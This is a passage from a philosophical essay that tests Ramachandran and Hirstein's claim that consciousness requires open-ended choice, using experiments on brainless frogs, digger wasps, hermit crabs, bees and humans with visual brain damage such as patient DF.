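The fourth premise depends most on the cases, and the coma patient gives it little support. Besides choice, coma takes away wakefulness, attention, speech and the ability to form new memories, and it greatly changes activity across the brain. Any of these changes might explain why the patient doesn't experience the light. To find out whether the number of outputs matters, we would need two cases that differ in little else.

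The pinprick comes closer to that, because it involves a single stimulus and a person who is awake throughout. But the two pathways differ in many ways besides their outputs. One runs through the spinal cord and back to the muscles, while the other goes up to the brain, involves far more cells, and connects with memory and emotion. Someone who thought experience depended on any of these differences could cite the same example as support.

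The delay before the pain is not good evidence either, because part of it is travel time. The nerve fibres that carry dull, burning pain conduct at roughly a metre a second, so a signal from the foot needs a second or more to reach the brain. Faster fibres carry a sharper pain, which people usually feel well within a second. So the gap between the movement and the burning pain need not be time spent preparing for a choice.

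Even a perfect correlation between qualia and open-ended outputs in people would not show that qualia require such outputs. Only muscle pumps blood inside the human body, but a heart-lung machine can pump blood without muscle. Similarly, all the processes with qualia in human brains could have open-ended outputs while other creatures have qualia without them. The people whom Ramachandran and Hirstein describe have both experience and choice or, in coma, apparently neither. We learn more from cases in which one is present without the other.

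### How many outputs are enough?

The second law also needs a number, or at least some way to tell enough outputs from too few. The bee fails with "one (or two)" outputs, while a person passes because the implications they can draw are "potentially infinite". Ramachandran and Hirstein don't say whether a creature with three outputs, or three hundred, would pass.

Ramachandran and Hirstein can't require only that a system have an alternative output, because a bee with two outputs would meet that requirement. They also can't require literally infinite outputs, since a human body has a limited number of muscles and can make only a limited number of distinguishable movements. Counting sequences of movements would give very large numbers, but so would counting a heater's on-off patterns. If sequences count, it is no longer obvious that the thermostat fails the test.

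Ramachandran and Hirstein might make their second law a matter of degree, as they do with the first, where the more irrevocable a percept is, the more vivid its quale may be. The second law would then be that the more a creature can do about something, the more vividly it feels it. The suffocating person is a problem for this version, and so is someone doubled up with cramp, who can do much less about it than someone with a mild itch but feels much more.

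It is also unclear which outputs count. An experimenter may tell a volunteer to press one of two buttons and do nothing else. Nobody thinks this instruction makes the screen look less vivid to the volunteer. The natural reply is that the volunteer could still stand up, swear or ask for a cup of tea. But then the experience would depend on actions that never happen, and it isn't obvious how those could make a difference to what someone feels now.

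Ramachandran and Hirstein also move between processes and whole creatures. They propose to decide whether a bee is conscious by asking whether it can use its dance for more than one output. But people also have processes with only one output. In one of their own examples, a driver sees a red car rushing up in the rear-view mirror and accelerates. They suggest that the acceleration might be a learned reflex, "a single behaviour", while the driver still sees the red car in front. The reflex evidently doesn't stop the driver from having qualia. By the same standard, if the bee's dance had only one use, that would show at most that the memory behind the dance lacks qualia, and the bee might still see flowers or feel heat. The thermostat is a simpler case because it has no other processes whose outputs might be more flexible.

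### From a function to a requirement

Ramachandran and Hirstein had a reason to expect the second law to hold beyond the human cases they described. They proposed that qualia evolved their features because they help with decisions that aren't automatic. If so, one might think that a creature with no decisions to make has no use for qualia and won't have any.

This doesn't follow, because something can exist without serving the function it evolved for. Raising the hairs keeps furry mammals warm by trapping a layer of air. People still get goose bumps when they are cold, although they have too little hair for it to help. Similarly, experience might have evolved to help animals choose and still occur in an animal that could no longer choose, or in a system that had whatever physical feature produces experience but never had any choices to make.

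The evolutionary story gives some support to a weaker conclusion. Natural selection tends not to maintain organs that use a lot of resources and do nothing, so if experience uses a lot of resources and is useful only for choosing, we should not expect to find much of it in animals that never choose. This doesn't make experience without choice impossible, and it doesn't apply directly to a thermostat, which didn't evolve by natural selection.

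Consciousness may also have more than one function. James observed that pain generally goes with harmful things, such as burns and suffocation, and pleasure with beneficial ones, such as eating when hungry. He argued that this would be a strange coincidence if feelings had no effects, because a burn might then just as well feel delightful. This is probably his best argument that feeling is useful, but it doesn't depend on choice. If pain helps by making an animal pull away, it could help even an animal that had no other response.

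### Circularity and the epiphenomenalist

Ramachandran and Hirstein recognised that it would be circular to dismiss the bee by saying that its memory, unlike a human memory of an episode, isn't conscious, because whether the bee is conscious was the question. They claimed that their laws avoid this problem, because we can find out how many things a bee does with its memory without first deciding whether it feels anything. They thought that the same three criteria would give clear answers about sleepwalkers, ants and the spinal cord of a paraplegic.

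Ramachandran and Hirstein are right that this isn't circular, since counting outputs is a real observation that could go either way. But the criteria come from humans, who can report what they feel, and we have no such reports from bees. Applying the criteria to bees assumes that the marks of experience in people are the marks of experience everywhere. That might be true, but counting a bee's outputs can't confirm it. Even a clear result is weak evidence until we have some reason to trust the test on that kind of creature.

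The other objection they considered comes from epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause experiences but experiences cause nothing. James attacked the same theory under an older name. An epiphenomenalist would say that a complete account of the brain need not mention qualia, so it is pointless to ask what qualia evolved to do.

Ramachandran and Hirstein conceded more than James did. They accepted that logic alone can't refute epiphenomenalism, and that it is the more economical view. But they denied that economy is a good guide to discovery. They thought science begins with bold conjectures, such as relativity, that the existing data don't demand. They also thought scientists should look for what is likely beyond reasonable doubt and not wait for absolute certainty.

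This is reasonable advice on how to do research, but a conjecture of this kind should predict something that its rival doesn't, and here the two views seem to predict the same behaviour. Suppose that the patient's unconscious vision did fail when he had to choose between two slots. Ramachandran and Hirstein could say that he needed qualia to choose, but an epiphenomenalist could say that the brain processes that make choices also happen to produce qualia, and that only the brain processes had any effect.

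The second law could therefore be true even if epiphenomenalism is true. Experience might always accompany flexible output without contributing to it, as an engine's noise accompanies its motion. But Ramachandran and Hirstein would then lose their evolutionary explanation for the connection, and with it their main reason to expect the connection in bees. They would have to show the connection separately in each kind of creature, starting with what that creature can do.

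## Testing animals for choice: the spinal frog, the digger wasp, the hermit crab and the bee

Nineteenth-century physiologists studied what an animal could do without knowing whether it felt anything, and their favourite subject was the frog. A frog can live for some time after an experimenter cuts off its head or destroys its brain with a needle. As long as the spinal cord is intact, its legs still respond when something irritates the skin. So if choosing is a sign of consciousness, an experimenter can test the spinal cord for consciousness by seeing whether a brainless frog ever chooses.

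### A frog that changes legs

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger reported an experiment on decapitated frogs. He put a drop of acetic acid on the inside of the thigh, just above the knee. The frog bent that leg and brushed the acid off with the back of its toes. Pflüger saw this 40 or 50 times, and the movement was always the same. It looked like an ordinary reflex, with a nerve path running from one patch of skin through the spinal cord to one group of muscles.

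He then cut off the lower part of another frog's leg and put acid on the same spot. He reasoned that a mere mechanism would repeat the same movement even though that movement could no longer remove the acid, whereas an animal acting with a purpose would try a different one. At first the frog moved its stump as if the foot were still there. Then it became restless and made several useless movements. Fairly often, it ended by straightening the injured leg, bending the other one and wiping the acid off with the sole of that foot. Pflüger concluded that the headless frog was choosing between means to an end and still had sensation and will. He thought the spinal cord produces a consciousness of its own.

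In *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (2016), the philosopher Alexander Klein traced the long dispute that followed. Once physiologists took care to record which parts of the brain they had destroyed, they soon agreed about what the frogs did, but they still disagreed about what this behavior proved.

Pflüger foresaw the objection that, with the foot gone, the acid stays on the skin longer and the stronger irritation might set off a second reflex. To test this, he kept putting fresh acid on the same spot in frogs with both feet. They went on wiping with the usual foot until the skin there stopped responding. But those frogs succeeded in wiping each time, so the experiment doesn't rule out a reflex that occurs only when wiping fails to bring relief.

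Some heating systems work like this. If a heat pump has run for a while and the room is still too cold, the thermostat turns on a backup electric heater. The system has changed its method but kept its goal, which is what Pflüger took as the sign of will. The frog's second movement is much harder to produce, since the foot has to reach a particular patch of skin. That shows that the cord can coordinate muscles very well, but not that anything in the cord is deciding.

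The philosopher Rudolph Lotze thought that the frog's nervous system had acquired these movements while the animal still had its brain, and could now run through them without consciousness. In a passage that Pflüger quoted, Lotze pointed out that bodies often do useful things their owners would never have thought of. He wrote that people asked how to get an object out of the windpipe are more likely to suggest surgery than coughing. Pflüger answered that even if some useful movements are involuntary, it doesn't follow that all of them are. This is right, but it shows only that Lotze hadn't proved his case, not that Pflüger's own view was correct.

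Klein describes a more serious difficulty for Lotze. If someone lays a brainless frog on its back, holds one of its legs straight up and puts acid on it, the frog raises the other leg to the same odd position and wipes. Almost no frog can have practised this movement. But Lotze could still be right if the frog acquired (or inherited) a general way of bringing a foot to any irritated spot, wherever its legs are. A cruise control can also handle new hills, because its formula covers them.

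### Levelling up and levelling down

Pflüger's chief ally in Britain was the critic and physiologist George Henry Lewes, who repeated the experiments and added his own. He first proposed two signs of sensation and will, spontaneity (acting from some inward impulse without an outside stimulus) and choice. He later dropped spontaneity and kept only the choice of means to an end.

Lewes expected a brainless frog to show any behaviour that his opponents accepted as a sign of consciousness. He thought they would then have to grant that the brainless frog was conscious, or admit that they had no reason to think an intact animal was. In one experiment he cut a frog's spinal cord halfway down the back. When he irritated the front half, the front legs crawled and dragged the hind legs. When he irritated the hind half, the hind legs tried to crawl and the front legs lay still. He argued that anyone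 who took the stillness of the hind legs to show that they had lost all will should say the same of the front legs, although these were still connected to the brain.

Thomas Huxley accepted the behaviour and took the side of the dilemma that Lewes had expected people to find intolerable. He held that purposive movement doesn't show that consciousness is in control, in a brainless frog or in anyone else. He also denied that the spinal cord has any consciousness, because people lose consciousness when the front part of the brain is badly injured, and he thought the same was probably true of other vertebrates. Lewes replied that an organ isn't the sole seat of a process just because the process stops without it. Breathing stops when the lowest part of the brain is destroyed, but it also needs lungs.

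Huxley admitted that logic could not refute the idea of a conscious spinal cord that has no way to pass its experience on to the brain, but he thought there was no reason to believe in one. This seems sensible as a working rule, but it relies on reports, and the cord could not give any even if it felt something.

Klein argues that no experiment settled the matter. Research that treated behaviour as reflexes did well, and by 1911 the physiologist Walter Cannon could tell students, with hardly any argument, that purposive movements "are not necessarily intended movements". Klein thinks that researchers have to adopt some outward sign of consciousness before they can learn anything about it from experiments. If he is right, the frog's change of legs is evidence of consciousness only for people who already accept such changes as a sign. The result is still useful to them, because they must either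 accept that the spinal cord is conscious or define choice more strictly.

### A frog that stays in warm water

The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz tried to refute Pflüger by looking for a response that a feeling animal should make but a brainless one does not. He slowly heated frogs in water. The encyclopedia article *Boiling frog* dates the experiment to 1869 and reports that a frog without a brain stayed where it was, while an intact frog tried to escape when the water reached 25 °C. Another encyclopedia entry, *Goltz, Friedrich Leopold*, dates it to 1860 and reports that Goltz thought the brainless frog's failure to react refuted the idea of a "spinal cord soul".

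A brainless frog will wipe away acid but stay in water that is slowly getting hotter. *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action*, a reply to Lewes, reports that in the later stages of heating the frogs also reacted less to chemicals, or not at all. This counts against the explanation that heating dulls only the frog's sensitivity to temperature. The paper adds that gradually heated water is a very slight stimulus, whereas even dilute sulphuric acid is a very strong one. On this account, the frog stays in the water because slow warming never irritates its skin sharply enough to set off a spinal reflex.

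That explanation greatly weakens Goltz's argument. If the cord responds mainly to sudden or strong stimuli, the experiment shows what kind of stimulus it needs, but not whether the frog feels anything when the stimulus is acid. A thermostat would also do better on Goltz's test than the brainless frog, because it turns the heater off at 20.5 °C however slowly the room has warmed. This is no reason to think that the thermostat is more likely than the frog to have feelings.

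Some of Goltz's other frogs had lost only their cerebral hemispheres, the uppermost part of the brain. If he irritated its hind legs, such a frog would hop towards the light of a distant window and go around a barrier in its way. When he moved the barrier to block that route, it took another. But Huxley described frogs in this condition as doing nothing of their own accord, not even eating unless someone put food in their throats. Since these frogs chose well between routes but never set out unprompted, Lewes had good reason to stop treating spontaneity and choice as signs of the same thing. He kept choice as the sign of feeling and dropped spontaneity. Someone as confident that the frogs feel nothing as Lewes was that they feel could have kept spontaneity and dropped choice.

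### The wasp that goes back to check

Unlike the brainless frog, which became famous for changing its behaviour, a digger wasp called *Sphex* became famous for failing to do so. In the popular story, the wasp stings a cricket to paralyse it, drags it to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to look around. She then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to look again. On one occasion, this happened forty times.

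The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in 1963, and Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made it well known. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. He called such behaviour totally opposite to what people feel they are about, particularly when they talk about their own consciousness.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the original observations and found that they were much less uniform. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who invented the test, reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times and that "her persistence vanquished mine". But he also tested another colony of the same species, where one wasp seized her cricket by the antennae after two or three attempts and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours sooner or later did the same. The next day, in a different place, he found wasps that fell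 for the trick every time. He decided that the stubborn wasps were normal and the others exceptional.

Later observers tried the test on several species, with these results:

| Observer | Wasps | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, several colonies | Some repeated the visit as long as he went on; others stopped after a few trials |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One *Sphex ichneumonea* | Pulled the prey straight in after about four repeats on two days and seven on another |
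| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Repeated up to twenty times, then stopped |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Repeated at most three or four times |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated all 15 times, 10 broke off and pulled the prey in, 5 gave up searching, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Wooldridge probably took the story from a popular biology book of 1931. He left out the Peckhams' result, which comes immediately after Fabre's forty repetitions in the same paragraph of that book.

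Going back into the burrow may also be useful. Teschner saw that some wasps turn round inside the burrow, so they have to go in before they can come out facing the prey. Brockmann thought the repeated visits were an adaptation to prey getting stuck in the entrance. One of Teschner's wasps was working on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times while she turned round. On the seventh attempt, she held it by the middle, braked it with her legs as she turned, and got it in.

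These results count against treating repetition as a sign that an animal is not conscious. In Brockmann's experiment, 12 wasps repeated the visit to the end and 10 of the same species did not. It would be very strange if only the 10 were conscious. When she tested 14 of her wasps again, 4 stayed in the loop and 5 broke out of it. The groups seem more likely to differ in persistence, or perhaps in memory. People with a temporary form of severe amnesia may ask where they are every few minutes and take each answer as new, though they are plainly conscious.

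But the wasps that escaped the loop haven't shown that they are conscious either. A designer could add a counter to the routine so that it skips the inspection after the fourth failure. This would take two or three more bits of memory than a thermostat has.

Keijzer suggests that people keep telling the wasp story partly because of how they recognise living agents. He cites an experiment by Barrett and Johnson in which people watched moving shapes that normally look alive. The shapes stopped looking alive when the viewers could start the display themselves. Perhaps the wasp likewise seems to become a machine when a person can make her repeat herself at will. Keijzer offers this only as a hypothesis, but it could apply to the thermostat too. The householder controls the thermostat completely, which may make it hard to see as something that could feel, whether or not being controlled has anything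 to do with feeling.

### Crabs and bees with two needs at once

More recent experiments test whether an animal weighs harm against something else it needs. A simple reflex would move the animal away from anything harmful no matter what it lost by moving, whereas an animal in pain might put up with the pain for a good enough reward.

In *Pain Experience in Hermit Crabs?* (2009), Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. These crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some species of shell to others. Only shocked crabs came out, and fewer left the preferred kind of shell than the other kind. Most of the crabs stayed in their shells. When Elwood and Appel then offered these crabs a new shell, the shocked ones approached it sooner, examined it for less time and were more likely to move in. The shock therefore affected a decision the crabs made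 after it had ended.

Insects can do something similar. In *Motivational Trade-Offs and Modulation of Nociception in Bumblebees* (2022), Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bees choose between unheated feeders and feeders heated to 55 °C, which is hot enough to harm them. The hot feeders held a 40% sugar solution, and the unheated ones held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the test. When both held 40%, the bees avoided the heat. The weaker the solution in the unheated feeders, the more often the bees fed from the hot ones.

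The feeders had different colours, and the bees used the colours they had learned to decide where to go. The trade-off must therefore have taken place in the brain. If the bees had been responding only to taste, a strong taste of sugar might have dulled the heat sensors in their bodies, and they would not have been weighing anything.

Crabs and bees both pass the test that the wasp was supposed to fail. Their behaviour is hard to explain as one reflex following another, but much easier to explain with simple arithmetic. Suppose a bee treats heat as equivalent to losing 15 percentage points of sugar. A hot feeder with 40% sugar is then worth the same as an unheated one with 25%, so it beats an unheated feeder at 10 or 20% and loses to one at 30 or 40%. With some random variation between visits, the bee will shift gradually towards the hot feeder as the alternative gets worse. (The 15 is invented,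 but some number would always fit a pattern of this kind.) A heating controller that balances warmth against the price of electricity does the same subtraction. The crabs' behaviour could have an even simpler explanation, since a good shell might only raise the strength of shock at which they leave.

Elizabeth Irvine (2020) argued this point in *Developing Valid Behavioral Indicators of Animal Pain*, using the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 nerve cells. These worms normally avoid certain concentrated solutions, but they will cross a barrier made of such a solution to reach food, and hungry worms cross more readily than well-fed ones. The worms are trading off harm against reward, yet few people think they feel pain. If they can make this trade-off without feeling pain, the trade-off by itself can't be good evidence that crabs feel pain.

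Someone who is confident that a trade-off is a sign of feeling can conclude that nematodes feel, just as Lewes concluded that spinal cords do. Irvine's argument works only for people who are more confident that the worm feels nothing than that the sign is reliable. Many people are, though probably largely because the worm is small and simple.

The usual reply is that nobody should rely on trade-offs alone. Jonathan Birch and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence on crabs, octopuses and their relatives for the British government, and used eight criteria, one of which is whether the animal makes trade-offs. Some of the others concern anatomy, such as whether the animal has receptors for harmful stimuli and whether these are connected to parts of the brain that combine information. Others concern behaviour, such as whether it tends its wounds, learns from harm in more than the simplest ways,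 or seeks out painkillers when injured.

Several signs are better evidence than one, provided they are reasonably independent. If a simple circuit that adds up harms and benefits could produce the trade-offs, the wound-tending and some of the learning, finding all of them would be weaker evidence than finding the same number of independent signs. The anatomical criteria help because they don't depend on behaviour, but they have little to do with choice.

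Trade-off experiments also can't show that an animal without a choice feels nothing. If an experimenter glued a crab into its shell and gave it the same shock, the crab couldn't leave, so its behaviour would no longer vary with the quality of the shell and it would fail the test. Hardly anyone would think the glue had stopped the shock from hurting.

### How many things can a bee do with a dance?

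Ramachandran and Hirstein's verdict on the honeybee rested on the doubtful claim that the memory behind its waggle dance serves only one or two outputs.

A dancing bee indicates the direction and distance of food, and she also carries its scent. In *Informational Conflicts Created by the Waggle Dance*, Christoph Grüter, Sol Balbuena and Walter Farina (2008) studied what happens when the dance and the scent indicate different places. The dancer indicated a site that was new to the other bees, but she smelled of food they had already collected elsewhere. In 93% of cases, the bees that followed her dance went back to the site they remembered. They usually ignored her directions even after following five or more runs of the dance.

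So what a dance follower does depends on her own memories as well as on the place the dance indicates, and a scent in the dark hive can bring one of those memories into use. The same kind of memory guides a forager's flight back to the food and, if the food is good enough, her own dance. In *Honey Bees Navigate According to a Map-Like Spatial Memory* (2005), Randolf Menzel and colleagues reported another use. They caught bees, released them in unexpected places and tracked them by radar. After searching for a while, some bees flew straight to the hive, while others flew to the feeder first and then home.

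Bees therefore use the memory of a feeding place in at least four ways: to fly back to it, to dance about it, to return to it when another bee brings in its scent, and to find the way home from somewhere unfamiliar. A sceptic could describe all four as "finding food and telling others" and count only two. The count depends on the description, as it did with the pupil. A fixed response rule, such as "if you know the scent, go where you last found it", could also produce the 93%.

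Bumblebees can also find a different way to reach the same goal, which is what Pflüger was looking for in his frogs. In *Bumblebees Show Cognitive Flexibility by Improving on an Observed Complex Behavior*, Olli Loukola and colleagues (2017) taught bees to roll a small ball to a target for sugar water, a task bees don't meet in nature. Other bees watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls, the only one that wasn't glued down. When these bees were tested with all three balls loose, they mostly took the easier option of moving the nearest one, even when it was a different colour from the ball they had seen used.

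If open-ended output is what matters, Ramachandran and Hirstein should be much less sure that bees lack qualia than they were in 1997. Their test might still be good, since the bee experiments are evidence only against the result they reported. But a bee's use of a memory seems to lie somewhere between a pupil's response to light and a person's use of the sight of yellow, and their test gives no clear answer for cases in between.

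## Feedback control without awareness in human movement

Unlike bees, people can report what they were aware of, so a researcher can watch a feedback loop steer someone's arm and then ask what the person noticed. In several well-known experiments, participants who were awake and could see well noticed nothing while the loop steered their arm.

### A target that moves while the eyes are moving

When someone looks towards an object off to one side, their eyes jump to it in a fast movement called a saccade. People are much less sensitive to movement during a saccade, which helps to explain why the world doesn't seem to lurch whenever they move their eyes. In 1986 Melvyn Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc used this reduced sensitivity to move a target without anyone seeing it move.

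Pélisson and Prablanc later helped to review this work in *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping* (Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues, 2013). The review describes how a volunteer had to look at a target and point to it. In tasks like this, the eyes usually start to move after about 200 milliseconds and the hand 50 to 100 milliseconds later. On some trials, in random order, the target jumped slightly nearer or farther during the saccade. The experimenters hid the volunteer's hand as soon as it began to move, so the volunteer couldn't guide it by sight.

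No volunteer reported that the target had jumped, but their hands followed it to its new position. The corrected movements took about as long as uncorrected ones, and the hand sped up and slowed down just as smoothly. In most older experiments, people corrected on purpose by adding a second small movement, which took extra time.

The volunteers didn't notice the jump because it looked like an ordinary error in their own eye movements. A saccade typically falls about 10% short, and a second, smaller one makes up the difference. If a target is 30 degrees to the side, the eyes land about 3 degrees short of it even when the target hasn't moved. A small jump only makes this error a little larger or smaller.

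Gaveau and colleagues explain the correction by a comparison. Once the eyes have landed, the brain has a better estimate of where the target is, and it compares this with its estimate of where the unseen hand is. The muscles then reduce the difference. This is a closed feedback loop whose set point, the target's position, can change during the movement.

Nobody reported a jump, but some people may have seen a faint flicker and not thought it worth mentioning. Making people choose between two displays is a stricter test. In *Automatic Online Motor Control Is Intact in Parkinson's Disease*, the experimenters moved the target by 3.5 or 7 cm during the saccade, expecting people to miss the small jumps and notice the large ones. To check, they paired each jump with a display in which the target stayed still and asked people to tell the two apart. People with Parkinson's disease could still make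 automatic corrections with and without awareness of the jump. So a loop that offers no choice can work in much the same way whether or not the person is aware of what it responds to.

Chua and Enns (2005), in *What the hand can't tell the eye*, used an illusion to make people misperceive which object had moved. An object that disappears briefly during a saccade seems to have moved when it reappears, whereas one that stays visible seems to have stayed still. Nine students pointed at the lower of two lights. During the saccade, one light jumped 2 cm, and either light, both or neither went out for a tenth of a second.

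The students' hands followed the real jumps. On average they landed 13 mm short of the original position when the target had jumped nearer and 19 mm beyond it when the target had jumped farther away, whichever light had gone out. But when only one light had gone out, the students reported that this light had jumped, even if it hadn't. A student could therefore point correctly to the new position of a target that seemed to have stayed where it was.

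Chua and Enns then told eight other students to stop pointing as soon as they saw the target jump. When only the target had gone out, the students broke off on more than 90% of trials, whether or not it had moved. When the target had jumped but only the other light had gone out, they broke off on fewer than 10%. Most of them reached the panel before they could stop, so they often cancelled a movement that had already landed in the right place.

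This is some of the best evidence for Ramachandran and Hirstein's idea that conscious vision is what people use to make choices. The students' deliberate response depended on what they seemed to see, and the information that steered their hands didn't help them make it. But Chua and Enns go slightly too far when they say that none of this information was available for stopping. When neither light went out, students stopped on about 62% of trials in which the target jumped and 37% of those in which the other light jumped. They must have had some usable information about the real jumps, and perhaps the blink of a light was a stronger cue.

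### Corrections that people try to stop

When people do notice a jump, they seem to notice it after the correction has begun. Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991), in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, asked people to reach for an object that sometimes moved just as they set off, and to say "Tah!" when they became aware of it. When the object moved, the hand reached peak acceleration after 107 milliseconds instead of the usual 120, so the movement had already changed. The "Tah!" came 420 milliseconds after the object moved. People took just as long to say it when they weren't reaching, and corrected just as quickly when they didn't have to speak, so neither task delayed the other.

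The gap of 313 milliseconds includes the time it takes to start speaking, so not all of it is a delay in awareness. Dennett and Kinsbourne also reject the idea that experience comes together at one place in the brain, and if they are right, there may be no exact moment at which the person became aware of the jump. Even so, the correction began too early for the person to have noticed the jump, decided what to do about it and then moved.

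If so, people might make the correction even after deciding not to. Pisella and colleagues (2000) tested this with a touch screen and four groups of six volunteers. Each volunteer pointed quickly at a green target. On a fifth of the trials, the target changed as the finger left its starting point. For two of the groups, the change was a jump to one side. The experimenters told one of these groups to follow the target and the other to stop at once without touching the screen.

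The volunteers told to stop still touched the new position on 9% of the jump trials, or about 86 of the group's 960. They realised what they had done and were very frustrated by it.

The corrections made by people told to stop occurred mainly in movements that lasted between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Shorter movements were over before the loop could change them, and longer ones left enough time to stop. The corrections were probably not careless mistakes, since those would have turned up in movements of any length. In movements of 200 to 240 milliseconds, people told to stop made corrections about as often as people told to correct, with no detectable difference between the two.

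The other two groups saw a green and a red target together, and the change was that the two swapped colours. Pisella and colleagues also tested a patient they call I.G., a 29-year-old woman whose stroke had damaged the back of the parietal lobe on both sides of her brain. (The parietal lobes lie towards the top and back of the head.)

| Change | Instruction | Healthy volunteers | I.G. |
|---|---|---|---|
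| Target jumps | Follow it | Mostly fast corrections | Mostly slow corrections |
| Target jumps | Stop | Unwanted corrections on about one trial in ten | No unwanted corrections |
| Colours swap | Follow the green target | Slow corrections only | Slow corrections only |
| Colours swap | Stop | No unwanted corrections | No unwanted corrections |

I.G. could see and describe the target's jumps, and she could stop her movement about as quickly as anyone else. Her stroke had removed the fast automatic correction but not her ability to respond on purpose. Healthy volunteers said redirecting a movement took less concentration than stopping it. I.G. found stopping easier, because to change direction she first had to work out which way the target had gone.

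The healthy volunteers who touched the screen against instructions couldn't withhold the movement, so in that sense they had no choice. Yet they knew that the target had jumped and that their hand had gone to the wrong place. Ramachandran and Hirstein could reply that this awareness came from other, more flexible processes in the same brain, and it probably did. If so, the experiment shows only that an automatic loop can run alongside conscious vision, which the pupil's response to light had already shown.

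Pisella and colleagues mention another patient, with damage to one frontal lobe. In a preliminary test, she corrected her movement on every jump trial instead of stopping as instructed, although she could repeat the instruction aloud throughout. She had much less control over the loop than the healthy volunteers, but it would be strange to conclude that the target looked any fainter to her.

### Patient DF and the two visual streams

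In 1988 carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a woman known as DF. She can see colours and fine detail, but she can't recognise objects by their shape or tell which way a line is tilted, a condition called visual form agnosia. In *Perception and action in 'visual form agnosia'*, Milner, Perrett and colleagues described a patient with this condition who still used visual patterns surprisingly well to control her hand.

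*How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes their best-known test, which used an upright disc with a large slot in it. The experimenters turned the disc to a different angle on each trial. When DF tried to say or show how the slot was tilted, her answers had little or nothing to do with its real angle. But she had no difficulty reaching out to put her hand or a card through it. Her hand began to turn the right way as soon as she started to reach, so she can't have been finding the angle by bumping into the edges. In a later version, she held a card and tried to match its tilt to the slot without moving her arm forward, and again she failed.

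Ramachandran and Hirstein's patient who posted an envelope appears to be DF, although they write "he". They call the case a type of blindsight, but DF isn't blind. She has no reportable experience of shape or tilt, though her experience of colour seems normal.

Goodale and David Milner explained such cases by dividing the brain's visual processing into two streams. Both begin in the visual cortex at the back of the head. The ventral stream runs down towards the temporal lobes and supports what people see, recognise and report. The dorsal stream runs up to the parietal lobes and guides movements as they happen. DF's damage is mainly to the ventral stream.

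DF's case alone would be weak evidence for this division, because posting a card might just be easier than describing a slot. Patients with the opposite problem provide stronger evidence. People with optic ataxia, which usually follows damage to the parietal lobes, can describe an object's size and tilt but often fail to shape or turn their hand to fit it. *Separate neural pathways for the visual analysis of object shape* (Goodale and colleagues, 1994) compared the two kinds of patient. If posting were just the easier task, nobody should lose it and keep the harder one. I.G. also had optic ataxia, and her lack of fast corrections fits this pattern.

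When DF reaches for a block, the gap between her finger and thumb widens in proportion to the block's width well before she touches it, as it does in healthy people. But if the experimenter takes the block away and asks her a couple of seconds later to show how she would have picked it up, her grip no longer varies with the block's width. Healthy people can still match their grip to the width fairly well, because they remember what they saw. *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* compares DF's failure after the delay with a task in which she only pretends to grasp a block but can still see it. In that task, her grip varied with the block's width as much as other people's did. This fits Ramachandran and Hirstein's view that a pathway with constantly refreshed input needs no memory.

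### Two slots at once

Ramachandran and Hirstein predicted that a patient like DF would fail to post a letter if she faced two slots at right angles. But they added that the system might instead always go for whichever slot it detected first.

Goodale, Jakobson and colleagues had reported a similar experiment in *The nature and limits of orientation and pattern processing supporting visuomotor control* (1994). They gave DF a T-shaped block to fit into a T-shaped opening set at various angles. She got it right about half the time, and on nearly all the other trials she held the block at right angles to the correct position. Her hand had followed one of the two lines of the T, but she couldn't reliably match stem to stem and bar to bar.

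A random guesser would have held the block at many different angles, but DF's hand settled on one of the two angles in the opening. If she had been holding a flat card and the opening had been a pair of crossed slots, either angle would have worked, and she might have succeeded every time. The result therefore counts against the prediction that she would fail, though only indirectly, because the actual opening, a T, had only one correct angle.

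It is consistent with Ramachandran and Hirstein's remark in brackets, but that remark makes their prediction hard to refute. They could explain a failure by saying that the system can't choose, and a success by saying that it took the first slot it found. A better test would be to ask the patient to post the card in the more upright of the two slots. She would then have to choose by tilt, which she can't report. If she could do this reliably while still unable to say which slot was more upright, Ramachandran and Hirstein would be wrong that the system guiding her hand can't choose.

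The colour swap in Pisella and colleagues' experiment gave healthy people a version of the two-slot problem. There were two possible targets, and the right one was whichever was green. Participants made no fast corrections, and Pisella and colleagues concluded that the automatic system uses only positions and sizes and doesn't select targets. This seems to support Ramachandran and Hirstein's view.

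However, colour may simply take longer to affect the hand. In 2008 Marjolein Veerman, Eli Brenner and Jeroen Smeets had people reach for a target that could swap places with another object after the hand had started to move. The target differed from the other objects in brightness, size, tilt, colour, shape or texture. People corrected quickly in every case, though about 50 milliseconds later for colour, shape and texture than for brightness, size and tilt. It seems a fast correction can depend on picking out one object from several. This weakens the claim that selecting a target always takes a slow, deliberate process. It doesn't show that people can select one unconsciously, because the study didn't test awareness.

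### Disputes about DF and blindsight

The psychologist Thomas Schenk has argued that the contrast between DF's actions and her perception comes partly from how researchers tested her. When she picks up a block, she feels its width and can use that to improve her next attempt. She gets no such feedback when she describes a block or shows its width with her fingers. *A Common Representation of Spatial Features Drives Action and Perception* treats this as a serious problem for any experiment that compares grasping real objects with reporting their size.

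In 2012 Schenk had DF reach for the reflection of an object in a mirror. When a real object was behind the mirror in the same place, her grip varied with its width. When there was nothing to touch, her grip matched the width no better than her judgements did. When she could touch a real object on only some of the trials, she did well again. Schenk concluded that she combines vision with touch, and that her vision for action isn't intact in the way Goodale and Milner had claimed.

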